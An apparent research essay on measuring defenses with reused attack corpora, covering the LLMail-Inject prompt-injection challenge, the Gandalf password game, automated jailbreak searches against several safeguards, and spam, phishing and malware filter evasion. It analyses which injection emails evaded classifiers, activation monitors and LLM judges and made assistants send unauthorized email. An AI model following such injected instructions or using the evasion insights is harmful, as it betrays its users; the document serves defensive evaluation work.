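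- Prompt Shield is a text classifier from Microsoft.
- TaskTracker compares a language model's activations before and after the model reads the emails, and looks for signs that it has drifted from the user's task.
- The LLM judge is a language model with instructions to flag injections.
- Spotlighting screens nothing. It marks the emails as data and tells the assistant not to follow instructions in them.
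- The last defense combined the other four.

For the second phase, in spring 2025, the organizers strengthened nearly all the defenses. They installed a newer text classifier and newer models inside TaskTracker, revised the judge's prompt, and gave the assistant protective instructions in every level. They also added a blocklist that rejected any sentence too similar to one from a successful phase 1 attack. They set the similarity threshold using machine-written paraphrases of each blocked sentence. Phase 2 contestants therefore had to find new wording as well as beat stronger defenses.

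Afterwards, the organizers ran each filter on the roughly 29,000 attacks that had made the assistant call its email tool (25,323 from phase 1 and 3,688 from phase 2).

| Filter | Recall, phase 1 attacks | Recall, phase 2 attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier, version 1 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text classifier, version 2 | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3.5 | 94.9% | 99.1% |
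| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Within a row the filter is the same, so the change comes from the attacks. Recall on the newer attacks fell by 18 points for the first text classifier and rose by more than 13 for TaskTracker on Phi-3. The judge still caught nearly everything, but its miss rate rose almost sixfold, from 0.6 to 3.5 percent. So it makes little sense to call one corpus harder than another without naming a filter.

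One possible explanation is that the phase 2 assistant had protective instructions, so an email had to be more forceful to get it to comply. More forceful emails may disturb the model's activations more, which is what TaskTracker measures, while the blocklist may have led attackers to use wording unlike what the text classifiers were trained on. This is a guess, because Abdelnabi and colleagues changed too many things between the phases to say how much each contributed to the lower success rate.

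The table also allows a rough test of how well replaying old attacks predicts a filter's recall on new ones. Contestants in phase 1 did not face the second text classifier or TaskTracker on Phi-4. Replaying their attacks gives a recall of 67.8 percent for the classifier and 88.1 percent for TaskTracker. On the phase 2 attacks, some of which targeted these two filters, recall was 48.7 and 99.8 percent. The replay therefore overestimated the classifier's recall by 19 points and underestimated TaskTracker's by 12.

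Comparisons between rows need more caution because the filters' false alarm rates differed. At the contest's thresholds, the text classifier flagged none of 1,000 real emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, while the judge flagged 5 percent. A looser threshold might have raised the classifier's recall considerably.

### Whose misses overlap

Abdelnabi and colleagues also report the recall of combined filters, where an attack counts as caught if any of them flags it. From these figures one can work out how well a filter does on the attacks that another one missed. The first text classifier missed 39.6 percent of the phase 1 attacks, and the classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 both missed 11.0 percent. TaskTracker therefore missed 11.0/39.6, or 28 percent, of the classifier's misses, and caught 72 percent. The same division for the other pairs gives this table:

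| Phase 1 attacks | Classifier v1's recall | TaskTracker Phi-3's recall | TaskTracker Phi-4's recall | Judge's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | 76% | 88% | 99.4% |
| Missed by classifier v1 | 0% | 72% | 81% | 99% |
| Missed by TaskTracker Phi-3 | 54% | 0% | 69% | 98% |
| Missed by TaskTracker Phi-4 | 36% | 39% | 0% | 97% |
| Missed by the judge | about 33% | about 33% | about 50% | 0% |

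Every filter does worse on another filter's misses than on the whole set, as one would expect if filters share weaknesses, but the size of the drop depends on the pair. Recall for TaskTracker on Phi-3 is only 4 points lower on the text classifier's misses, so testing it on those attacks alone would have given nearly the right figure. Recall for TaskTracker on Phi-4 is 19 points lower on the misses of the other TaskTracker filter. The overlap formula predicts this larger drop between related filters.

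The attacks that the judge missed carry over best to other defenses. There were only about 150 of them, and they got past the text classifier and TaskTracker on Phi-3 roughly two times in three. The published figures are rounded, so the last row is uncertain by about 15 points either way. Two of the winning teams also reported that an attack that beat the judge usually beat Prompt Shield and TaskTracker, while Spotlighting required a different approach. Attacks seem to carry over more easily from a strict filter to a lax one than in the other direction, as they did in the threshold example.

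However, these rows group attacks by the filter that missed them, not by the filter their writers were trying to beat. They show the effect of selection on a mixed pool of attacks. The judge's 99.4 percent comes from a pool written largely against other defenses. But in the level where attackers had to make GPT-4o-mini leak a figure from another email, about a third of the teams that attacked the judge eventually got through.

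### Hidden attacks are often weak attacks

In phase 1, about 180,000 submissions reached the assistant undetected, and 7,200 of them (4 percent) made it call the email tool. Of the 183,000 detected submissions, 34,000 (about 19 percent) made it call the tool. The organizers interpret this as a trade-off in which instructions that are clearer to the assistant also tend to be easier for the filter to detect.

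The comparison probably exaggerates how much evading detection weakens an attack. Contestants sent some harmless emails to see how a filter would react, and those count as undetected and ineffective. A language model labeled about a fifth of the phase 1 prompts as not clearly attacks. Leaving those out would raise the 4 percent only to about 7, even if all of them had gone undetected. The undetected group also includes all submissions to the Spotlighting levels, where no filter screened submissions and the defense itself made tool calls rarer.

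Evading a filter very likely still makes an attack somewhat less effective against the assistant. If a team runs the emails that evaded the original filter through its new filter and counts whatever passes as a successful attack, it will overstate the danger, because some of those emails would not change what its assistant does. The team also has to run the assistant on the emails that pass.

### Newer models and other tasks

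Contestants tuned their emails to Phi-3 and GPT-4o-mini. Abdelnabi and colleagues later replayed the dataset on four other models and counted unauthorized tool calls, so the results measure the models' behavior rather than any filter's.

| Model | ASR on replayed attacks |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 32% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 22.8% |

Meta trained SecAlign to resist prompt injections, and its attack success rate on earlier benchmarks had been below 5 percent. GPT-5's rate had been at most 0.2 percent on a set of benchmarks for agents. Those benchmarks mostly insert different tasks into a few fixed templates, while the contest emails often read like ordinary office mail. So attacks written against one defense can be a much more demanding test of another than a purpose-built benchmark, if the people who wrote them were inventive.

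GPT-4o, the model most closely related to GPT-4o-mini, did worst. This fits the finding that similar models share weaknesses, but four models that differ in size, age and training are too few to confirm it.

The attacks also survived a change of task. The organizers put the same emails in a data file and asked a coding agent running on GPT-4o to summarize it. The ASR was 37 percent, compared with 58 percent for the original email assistant. The agent still had a tool for sending email, so the attackers' goal made sense in its new setting. For goals that didn't, a language model rewrote successful attacks, and these reached 28 percent when the aim was to upload a file and 45 percent when it was to delete calendar entries. Since the wording changed, the last two figures measure the reuse of an idea rather than a replay. (The organizers also had a model compose entirely new attacks from a list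 of the contestants' techniques, with some success.)

### Random assignment in Gandalf

None of this isolates how a defense affects the attacks people write. Comparing LLMail-Inject with another dataset, such as Tensor Trust, would not isolate that effect either. Besides their defenses, the two differ in their players, goals, models, feedback and dates, any of which could explain why the attacks look different.

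Pfister and colleagues dealt with this by running part of the Gandalf password game as a randomized trial. The game randomly assigned each player one of three OpenAI models and one of three versions of the chatbot: a general assistant, a summarizer or a bot that discusses only wizards. Everyone started with an undefended tutorial and a level with a weak protective prompt. They then faced three defenses in random order: a check for forbidden words, a second call to the language model that looked for leaks, and a long, detailed protective prompt. A final level combined all three defenses. The trial collected 279,675 prompts in about five weeks.

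When the order of the defenses is random, players who face the word check first are on average similar to those who face the long prompt first, and both groups have the same goal and the same chatbot. Any systematic difference between their prompts is therefore due to the defense.

To compare the defenses on identical attacks, the researchers took the last prompt of each session on the three middle defenses, from the general and wizard versions, and resubmitted it to all three. They left out prompts that the weak protective prompt already blocked. Only 14.5 percent of the remaining prompts were blocked by all three defenses, and about 13 percent got past all three. The other prompts, nearly three-quarters, were blocked by one or two defenses.

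Part of this result follows from how the researchers chose the prompts, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that attacks are specific to the defense they target. The last prompt of a winning session had already got past one of the three defenses, so it could be among the 14.5 percent blocked by all three only if that defense blocked it the second time. Between 7 and 85 percent of sessions ended in a win, depending on the defense, the model and the version, so a large part of the sample had little chance of being blocked by all three. The share blocked by all three would probably be larger among fresh attacks.

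Refusals are also hard to count. The researchers identified them by searching the answers for stock phrases, such as apologies. When they resubmitted the prompts to the newer GPT-4o, more of the prompts appeared to succeed, but many of the answers didn't reveal the password even though they contained none of those phrases.

Even with randomization, players at different levels differ, because they have to beat one level to reach the next. For the summarizer running on GPT-3.5, the weak prompt stopped 68 percent of players, while the same prompt plus the leak checker stopped only 43 percent. The checker can't have made the chatbot easier to attack. The second group did better because all of its players had already beaten the weak prompt.

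The same problem affects the three middle defenses. A player who meets the word check second has just beaten either the leak checker or the long prompt, and far fewer people beat the long prompt. Players also reuse attacks that just worked. The cleanest comparison would use only whichever of the three defenses each player met first, within one model and one version of the chatbot. Comparing across models is harder because the players who beat the weak prompt differ from model to model.

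Knowing an attack for each component of the final level was rarely enough to beat them combined. Everyone who reached that level had beaten its three components one at a time, but only 3 to 6 percent of them beat the combination.

### Testing every attack on every defense

The cleanest evidence would be a table of attack success rates, with a row for each defense the attacks were written against and a column for each defense they were tested on. The diagonal cells would show how each defense does against attacks written for it, and the other cells would show how it does against attacks replayed from other defenses. The defender-specific bias is the difference between a column's diagonal cell and the rest of that column.

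Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, filled in such a table with automated attacks. Their program took 100 harmful requests and searched for combinations of stock sentences that would get Vicuna-7B, an older open model, to answer them. It ran separately against seven safeguards and against the bare model, and they then tried the final prompts from all eight searches on everything. Part of the result looks like this, with each cell giving the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer:

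| Search aimed at | Likelihood filter | Warning prompt | Scrambled copies | Guard model | No defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.68 |
| Warning prompt | 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.73 |
| Scrambled copies | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.74 |
| Guard model | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| No defense | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

The likelihood filter blocks improbable-looking text. The guard model is a language model trained to classify prompts and answers. The "scrambled copies" defense answers several altered copies of a prompt and goes with the majority.

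In the full table, the safeguard that receives the prompts (columns) accounts for 97.7 percent of the variance in success rates, and the search that produced them (rows) accounts for 0.7 percent. With the guard model excluded, prompts succeeded 71.7 percent of the time on the safeguard they were made for and 69.5 percent of the time on the others.

The last column shows that most of the safeguards let nearly all the prompts through, so the attacks had little to overcome and the results don't demonstrate nearly perfect transfer. The likelihood filter blocked none of the 800 prompts, so its numbers are identical to those of the bare model. Four of the seven safeguards passed at least 770 prompts untouched. Alotaibi and Ahmed therefore recommend including the undefended model in any test of this kind.

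The design also made the rows similar. Every search against a safeguard started from prompts that had already worked on the model without safeguards, and where a safeguard blocked nothing, nothing pushed the search away from those prompts. Human attackers who start from scratch would probably produce rows that differ more.

For the guard model, the success rate depended much more on the attack program than on which defense the prompts were gathered against. Prompts from searches against other defenses succeeded at most 2 percent of the time, and those from a search against the guard model itself succeeded 3 percent of the time, so replaying the other prompts would have given a nearly correct estimate. A second program, in which a language model rewrites its own requests after reading the replies, succeeded 19 percent of the time with about a thirtieth of the tries. A corpus can therefore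 mislead because all its contributors used the same method, even if the source filter hardly biased it.

In a repeat of the test on Llama 2, which refuses more readily, a filter that reads the model's activations blocked 514 of the 800 prompts. The outcomes were almost the same as with no filter, because nearly every prompt it blocked would have failed anyway. Someone who only replayed the corpus through the filter and counted blocks would have concluded that it stopped 64 percent of attacks.

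The contests with human attackers fill much less of the table. The LLMail-Inject replay has six columns but only two rows, one for each phase, and each row mixes attacks on all of that phase's defenses. Gandalf's published replay has three columns and one mixed row. The SaTML competition fills only the diagonal, where attacks are tested on the defense they were written against. Tensor Trust compares models rather than defenses, using attacks already known to transfer.

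Much of the missing part could be filled in without a new contest. LLMail-Inject and Gandalf both record which defense each prompt targeted, so the mixed rows can be split by defense. Microsoft has not released its text classifier, but the organizers published how it classified every submission, so its column can be split too.

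## What do spam, phishing and malware filters show?

Filters for spam, phishing pages and malware have faced real attackers for decades. Their history confirms that attackers respond to the filter in use. But much of what these filters miss has little to do with clever evasion. A corpus can give misleading results because it is old, as well as because attackers wrote it for a different filter.

### Spam as a game

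Early spam filters often used naive Bayes, which scores each feature of a message, such as a word, separately and adds up the scores. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) recount in *Adversarial Classification* that these filters worked well until spammers learned to disguise their wording. When the filters' makers adjusted, spammers invented new disguises. This history doesn't show how much spam aimed at one filter differs from spam aimed at another.

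Dalvi and colleagues turned the contest into a game between a filter and an adversary. For a message $x$ with features $x_i$, the filter computes

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam}\mid x)}{P(\text{harmless}\mid x)}=\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{harmless})}+\sum_i\log\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(x_i\mid\text{harmless})}$$

and blocks the message if the total exceeds a threshold. Every edit has a cost for the spammer, who won't change an email so much that it stops selling the product. The spammer looks for the cheapest set of edits that brings the total below the threshold, which the paper calls the minimum cost camouflage. If even that costs more than getting through is worth, the spammer leaves the email alone.

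The cheapest way to disguise spam depends on how a filter scores it, so spammers can send different emails to two equally strict filters. Suppose an email is 3 points over the threshold of both filter A and filter B. One edit lowers A's score by 4 points and B's by 1, and a second edit does the reverse. Each edit costs 2 cents, and an email that arrives earns 5 cents. A spammer facing A makes only the first edit. If someone replays that email against B, it is still 2 points over the threshold, so B blocks it and appears to have perfect recall. But a spammer facing B would make the second edit and get through. Replaying B's spam against A would overstate A's recall in the same way.

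If an email earned only 1 cent, neither edit would be worth making. Spammers would send the same text to everyone, and the replay would be accurate. So the model predicts that low-value attacks are less closely fitted to their target filter than high-value ones.

In the paper's experiments on spam, a filter that anticipated the camouflage greatly outperformed a standard one. But the model assumes that each side knows all of the other's costs and parameters. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek call perfect knowledge of the filter unrealistic and study how an attacker could learn enough about a filter to evade it. Their algorithms learn enough efficiently when the filter adds up weighted features, as naive Bayes does.

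A large service's filter may be much harder for attackers to learn about. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe Facebook's spam detector, which has four layers that mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that rely on sending many test messages. The verdict is delayed and combines results from several layers, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused it. Spam that gets through has beaten the whole system, so it is a mistake to treat it as a collection of attacks on the last classifier alone.

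### Phishing pages that a commercial detector missed

Apruzzese and colleagues also obtained data from a security company whose deployed detector uses deep learning to recognize phishing websites. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 phishing pages, so experts had to check them by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the detector's training set. The researchers attribute most of the failures to "natural" changes that developers could not have predicted, and they found no evidence that attackers had used gradients.

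They also examined 100 pages that did seem to contain deliberate evasion. The most common changes were simple alterations to how a page displayed a company's name or logo. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the counts. Two researchers inferred these strategies by looking at the pages and could not ask the attackers. Yuan and colleagues note that it is hard to verify that the alterations caused the misses without access to the detector.

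If most of a detector's misses come from gaps in its training set, a dataset of those misses is specific to that detector even if no attacker adapted to it. Another detector trained on different data will have different gaps, so it may do well on the pages the first one missed and still miss just as many overall.

The way a company finds its filter's misses narrows the collection further. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe this process at a company they call Sigma, whose detector compares each website with those of known brands. The detector treats a site as phishing if its confidence that the site is imitating a brand is high, and as harmless if its confidence is low. Only sites in between go to a queue for human analysts. Phishing pages that the detector treats as harmless never enter the queue, so a corpus drawn from it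 contains near misses but leaves out the worst failures. A similar detector would probably catch more of the near misses than of the pages left out, so its recall on such a corpus would look too good.

A phishing page that passes the detector still has to fool a person. Yuan and colleagues showed screenshots to 470 participants. Half saw ordinary phishing pages, and half saw pages that had evaded a detector. Participants spotted the real evasive pages more easily than the ordinary ones. This resembles the trade-off in the email challenge, where messages that escaped detection were less likely to make the assistant act. However, the evasive and ordinary pages came from different collections, so evasion may not fully explain the difference. In a more controlled part of the study, the researchers altered phishing pages themselves. Three of the four kinds of alteration left the pages about as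 convincing as unaltered ones, while the fourth, adding typos, made them easier to spot.

### The same ten pages against eight detectors

Since 2019, contestants in the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition have tried to evade several detectors at once. It began with a malware round, announced in Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, in which contestants modified fifty malicious files to evade up to three open models while keeping the files working. The organizers added a track for defenders in 2020, according to CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes*. The winning defense, described in *Against All Odds* (2020), combined several different classifiers and tracked earlier submissions.

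In the 2022 phishing track, every contestant received the same ten phishing pages and tried to get each of them past eight detectors. A page passed if the detector scored it below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gao, Ampel and Samtani (2024), in *Evading Anti-Phishing Models*, published their team's scores for three attempts. They first reused the approach of the 2021 winners, which had beaten every detector that year. They then developed a new method and improved it. This table, worked out from their scores, gives the number of pages out of ten that passed each detector:

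| Attempt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 approach | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| New method | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| New method, improved | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 6 |

The overall success rates are 25, 50 and about 85 percent, but these are averages. In the first two attempts, each detector either passed all ten pages or blocked all ten, so ten pages altered in the same way were effectively one attack. A corpus with thousands of files made by a few methods may likewise contain far fewer independent tests than files.

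The eight detectors may not be fully independent either. On an unaltered page, detectors 0 and 2 gave identical scores, as did 1 and 3, 4 and 6, and 5 and 7. This suggests that the eight detectors were variants of fewer models.

The first two rows also show that naming the source defender is not enough to describe a corpus. Both sets of pages got past detector 0, so either could serve as a corpus of attacks on it. But detectors 2 and 6 would have a recall of 100 percent on the first set and zero on the second.

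According to Gao and colleagues, the organizers had retrained the detectors on the previous year's submissions. The retraining worked against the 2021 approach for six of the eight detectors. Testing the detectors only on that approach would have given an average recall of 75 percent, compared with about 15 percent against the team's improved method. The 15 percent figure somewhat understates the detectors' performance, because several of the altered pages no longer looked like the originals and so earned no points under the rules. The team finished third with 46 of 80 possible points.

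### Malware that some 70 products missed

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a newer malware benchmark, contains files that had escaped many antivirus products at once. The researchers collected more than 3.2 million files first submitted between September 2023 and December 2024 to VirusTotal, a service that runs each file through about 70 antivirus products. They recorded the verdicts within a day of a file's first submission and again at least 90 days later. They labeled a file malicious if at least five products without known business ties flagged it in the latest scan, and harmless if none did. They discarded the rest.

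The benchmark's "challenge set" consists of 6,315 malicious files that no product had flagged at first. The source defender is therefore the whole group of products, which acts like one very strict filter that blocks a file if any product flags it. Unlike a pool of several filters' misses, this set excludes files that exploit a quirk of only one product, so it should depend less on any one product than the phishing company's queue depends on its detector. These files are probably hard for a new filter too, just as the emails that got past the strict judge in the email challenge tended to get past other filters.

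However, the 70 products are not all independent. Some license each other's engines or share data, so Joyce and colleagues counted only unrelated products when they labeled files. The benchmark also labels a malicious file as harmless if every product still missed it at the later scan. The challenge set is therefore limited to malware that the industry was slow to recognize but did eventually recognize.

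Joyce and colleagues used files from the first 52 weeks to train a classifier based on decision trees, then tested it on files from the next 12. They also tested it on the challenge set, mixed with the harmless files from the ordinary test, and reported two summary scores. ROC AUC is the probability that the classifier rates a random malicious file as more suspicious than a random harmless one. PR AUC averages precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 1 on both.

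| Malicious files in the test | Malware share | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 50% | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Challenge set | 2% | 0.954 | 0.572 |

Part of the large fall in PR AUC comes from the mix of files, since precision drops when malware is rare, even if the malware is no harder to detect. This effect can be strong, as the results for separate file types show. The classifiers for Android apps and PDFs have almost the same ROC AUC on their challenge files, 0.910 and 0.907, but their PR AUCs are 0.24 and 0.78. Malware makes up about 1 percent of the Android evaluation and 12 percent of the PDF one.

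ROC AUC is better for comparing the two sets because it doesn't depend on the mix of malicious and harmless files. By this measure, the classifier ranks a malicious file below a harmless one about 0.3 percent of the time on the ordinary set and 4.6 percent of the time on the challenge set, roughly fifteen times as often. The challenge files are therefore harder even for a classifier that their authors hadn't tried to evade.

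This classifier is not a completely independent target, because it was trained on labels from the same antivirus products and so may miss some of the same malware.

### Old attacks and attacks on someone else

An old corpus can mislead because attacks have changed since people collected it, or because the attackers were aiming at a different filter. Let $m_t(a,b)$ be the share of attacks aimed at filter $a$ at time $t$ that filter $b$ misses. Someone who replays old attacks on filter A against filter B measures $m_{\text{then}}(A,B)$, but the operator of B wants to know $m_{\text{now}}(B,B)$. The error splits into two parts:

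$$m_{\text{now}}(B,B)-m_{\text{then}}(A,B)=\big[m_{\text{now}}(A,B)-m_{\text{then}}(A,B)\big]+\big[m_{\text{now}}(B,B)-m_{\text{now}}(A,B)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change over time, which researchers call drift, and the second is the difference between defenders. Suppose B misses 10 percent of last year's attacks on A, 25 percent of this year's attacks on A, and 40 percent of this year's attacks on B. Replaying last year's attacks on A then underestimates B's current miss rate by 30 points, 15 due to the age of the attacks and 15 due to the change of defender. Using fresh attacks on A would remove only the 15 points due to age.

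Malware researchers measure drift by training a classifier on files up to one date and testing it on later ones. The ordinary EMBER2024 test does this, and the near-perfect scores suggest that up to 12 weeks of drift did little to reduce performance. The challenge files come from all 64 weeks, 52 of which are in the training period. Most of them are therefore no newer than the training data, so drift can't be the main reason they are harder.

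When Joyce and colleagues separately tested 2,709 files from 75 malware families that appear in the test period but not in the training data, PR AUC fell to 0.899. That was still far higher than the challenge set's 0.572, even though malware made up only 0.9 percent of this evaluation, less than half its share in the challenge evaluation. So neither the rarity of malware nor its novelty seems enough to explain the challenge result. Files that slipped past every product seem to be harder to detect for reasons beyond these two.

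People often reuse attack corpora that are much older than twelve weeks. *EXE-Bench* (2026) covers a longer gap by training every detector on files from 2017 or earlier and testing them on a collection from January and April 2022, sorted into quarters. It also evaluates deliberate attacks on the detectors, so a detector that still works on newer files isn't assumed to resist evasion.

We can learn little about the second bracket from time-ordered tests. Nobody was trying to beat the EMBER2024 classifier, so both of its scores come from malware aimed at other defenders. Even the first bracket rarely reflects time alone, because antivirus makers keep updating their products and malware authors respond. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out in 2004 that learning methods designed for drift let the data change over time but don't let the change depend on the classifier.

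Two collections can also differ in what their curators chose to include. In *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026), classifiers did much worse on a dataset full of obfuscated malware, whose code is deliberately disguised. Adding that dataset to the training data made the classifiers worse on SOREL-20M, a large general collection. A tester therefore can't tell why recall fell between two corpora from the drop alone. To isolate drift, the tester needs attacks from different dates that were aimed at the same defender and collected in the same way. To isolate the effect of the defender, the tester needs attacks from one period against different defenders, as in the Gandalf trial.

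## Is a test set built to fool one model fair to others?

People who evaluate language models often build a hard test by keeping only the examples that an existing model gets wrong. Researchers call that model the adversary, and it corresponds to the source defender of an attack corpus. Filtering a test against one more model takes only computing time, while gathering attacks on one more filter takes a new group of attackers. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) could therefore run the full cross-comparison that most of the attack studies lack. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, they filtered four tests against each of 18 models in turn, then gave every filtered version to all 18.

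### How AFLite filters a test

In two of the tests, MNLI and SNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The man is asleep" contradicts "The man is playing the guitar." The other two, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA, are multiple-choice tests of common sense. The models were standard at the time, such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and had between 45 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

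The filtering algorithm, AFLite, removes examples that are easy for the adversary. Its inventors applied it to whole datasets, before anyone split them into training and test examples. Phang and colleagues changed it so that the test examples never influence the filtering:

1. Train the adversary on a small part of the training data (a tenth of it for MNLI and SNLI), and use it to convert every example into a list of numbers.
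2. Fit a simple classifier to those numbers on a random sample of the training examples, and let it predict the label of every test example. Do this 64 times with different samples.
3. Delete each test example that at least 48 of the 64 classifiers (75 percent) label correctly.
4. Delete the most predictable training examples as well, up to a fixed quota, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when a round finds too few predictable training examples to fill the quota.

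With most adversaries, more than half of the test examples disappeared in the first round.

This rule is milder than keeping only the attacks that evaded a filter, because an example stays in the test even if 40 of the 64 classifiers get it right. The researchers also trained the tested models separately from the adversary, and on much more data. A model can therefore score above zero on examples filtered by the adversary version of the same model, whereas a source filter tested on its own misses always scores zero.

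### Lower scores and unstable rankings

Filtering with a stronger adversary generally made the test harder for both the adversary and other models. Most models scored between 80 and 90 percent on the full MNLI test. After filtering with the strongest adversary, the large version of DeBERTa v3, none scored above 45 percent, and guessing would give about 33. Scores fell less on the two multiple-choice tests, where most models stayed far above chance even with the strongest adversaries.

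A few of the weakest models instead did slightly better on three of the tests as the adversary got stronger. Phang and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on simple rules of thumb. A weak adversary leaves in the examples that break those rules, and other weak models then fail on them too. A stronger adversary gets many of these examples right and so removes them.

The order of the models also changed with the adversary. On Cosmos QA and SocialIQA the better models still tended to rank higher, but on MNLI and SNLI the strong adversaries scrambled the ranking. Much of this could be noise, because all the models scored between about 35 and 45 percent against the strong adversaries. On a test of 1,000 examples, a score of 40 percent has a standard error of about 1.5 points, while 18 models spread evenly over ten points are only about 0.6 points apart.

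Nearly all of the models fell several places in the ranking when an adversary that started from the same pretrained model filtered the test set. The exceptions were the weakest models, which had no room to fall, and no model rose. Noise doesn't explain this, because random shuffling would have made models in the lower half of the table rise more often than they fell.

The earlier arithmetic with filters A, B and C predicts this handicap. The experiment also shows that a shared pretrained base is enough to produce it, even when the two models are trained separately afterwards. Two companies that build filters on the same public model are in that position, possibly without knowing it.

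In a later version of the paper, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2022) added a third method, TextFooler, which rewords existing examples until the adversary gets them wrong. It also made the tests harder and the ranking dependent on the adversary. All of these results come from models that are small and old by current standards, and most of the models were of a single type that classifies text rather than writing it. Many injection detectors are still of that type, so the results may carry over to filters better than to chatbots.

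### Tests that people wrote against a model

AFLite only selects from examples that already exist. In model-in-the-loop collection, people write new examples and see at once whether the adversary model got them wrong. This is closer to how contestants attack a filter. Phang and colleagues examined two test sets collected this way.

The first was ANLI, which has the same task as MNLI and was written in three rounds. Writers tried to fool BERT-Large in round 1 and RoBERTa-Large in rounds 2 and 3. Phang and colleagues trained their models on MNLI and SNLI, then tested them on ANLI. About half of the models scored no better than chance on round 1, though the stronger ones did clearly better. On rounds 2 and 3, nearly all scored at chance, apart from the largest DeBERTa models.

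RoBERTa-Large scored well below chance on the two rounds written to fool it. A model that finds a test too hard scores about as well as someone guessing, so a score below chance means the model favored wrong answers systematically. It did so even though the researchers had trained their own copy, on less data than the copy the writers had faced. The writers had evidently found mistakes that RoBERTa-Large makes even after retraining.

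AdversarialQA, in which the model has to find the answer to a question in a passage, gave a less lopsided result. It has three separate parts, written against three adversaries of increasing strength (BiDAF, BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large). The parts written against stronger adversaries were harder for all the models, and the better models still did better on them. The adversary itself seemed to suffer only slightly more than the others. With just two of the adversaries among the 18 models, Phang and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about human-written tests. (Whether such examples are useful for training is a separate matter.)

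### Mislabeled items collect among the misses

A test set built from one filter's failures also concentrates labeling errors. Suppose a corpus contains 10,000 items labeled as attacks, of which 200 are really harmless. A filter with 95 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate misses 490 of the 9,800 real attacks and correctly passes 190 of the 200 harmless items. A curator who keeps everything that got through has 680 "evasions", of which 28 percent are mislabeled, compared with 2 percent of the original corpus.

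If $e$ is the share of mislabeled items in the corpus, $r$ the filter's recall and $f$ its false-positive rate, the mislabeled share of the evading subset is

$$\frac{e(1-f)}{e(1-f)+(1-e)(1-r)}$$

As recall improves, the real attacks drop out of the subset and the mislabeled items stay:

| Filter's recall | Real attacks missed | Harmless items passed | Mislabeled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,960 | 190 | 9% |
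| 95% | 490 | 190 | 28% |
| 99% | 98 | 190 | 66% |

Keeping only the items that several filters miss makes the mislabeled share larger. Suppose two filters each have 95 percent recall and a 5 percent false-positive rate, and their mistakes are independent. Both miss only about 25 of the real attacks, but both pass about 181 of the harmless items, so 88 percent of what remains is mislabeled. If the filters share weaknesses, they miss more of the same real attacks, and the mislabeled share is lower.

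These errors distort the score of the next filter. Suppose a second filter has the same error rates as the first, but makes independent mistakes, and is tested on the first filter's 680 evasions. It flags 95 percent of the real attacks and 5 percent of the harmless items, 475 in all. Its measured recall is therefore 70 percent, although its true recall is 95 percent, because the harmless items are counted as attacks and not because the real attacks are harder for it. A filter that blocked every message would get a perfect score, so a developer who tunes a filter on this subset will tend to make it block too much.

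This is less of a problem for a corpus whose labels are based on what each attack did. In the email challenge, for example, the organizers could count the emails that made the assistant call its email tool, which a harmless email would rarely do.

The AFLite experiment contains signs of the same effect. Five people had labeled each test example in MNLI and SNLI, and the tests' creators had accepted an example only if at least three of them agreed. Phang and colleagues could therefore measure how well the annotators agreed on the examples that each adversary left in:

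| Adversary | Its score on the full MNLI test | Agreement on the remaining MNLI examples |
|---|---|---|
| None (full test) | – | 88.5% |
| Smallest MiniBERTa | 60.2% | 87.2% |
| BERT-Base | 82.7% | 81.3% |
| RoBERTa-Large | 89.6% | 75.4% |
| DeBERTa v3 Large | 90.8% | 73.2% |

The lowest possible agreement is 60 percent (three people out of five), so 73.2 percent is not far above the minimum. Agreement was about 91 percent on the examples that AFLite deleted in its first round, whichever model was the adversary. SNLI shows the same pattern.

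Disagreement among annotators is weaker evidence than a known error. Phang and colleagues can't tell whether the remaining examples are mislabeled, ambiguous, or so difficult that careless annotators get them wrong. The cause matters little for scoring. When two of five people reject the official answer, a model that gives their answer loses the point, so the ranking depends on which of the disputed answers each model gives.

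People who write the examples can add to the problem. Samuel Bowman, who co-wrote the AFLite study, points out in a later talk that the usual writing interfaces make it easy to settle borderline cases against the model. *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* describes this as an accident rather than cheating. A writer who succeeds only when the model is wrong, and who also supplies the right answer, has a reason to resolve every doubtful case against the model.

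### Humanity's Last Exam

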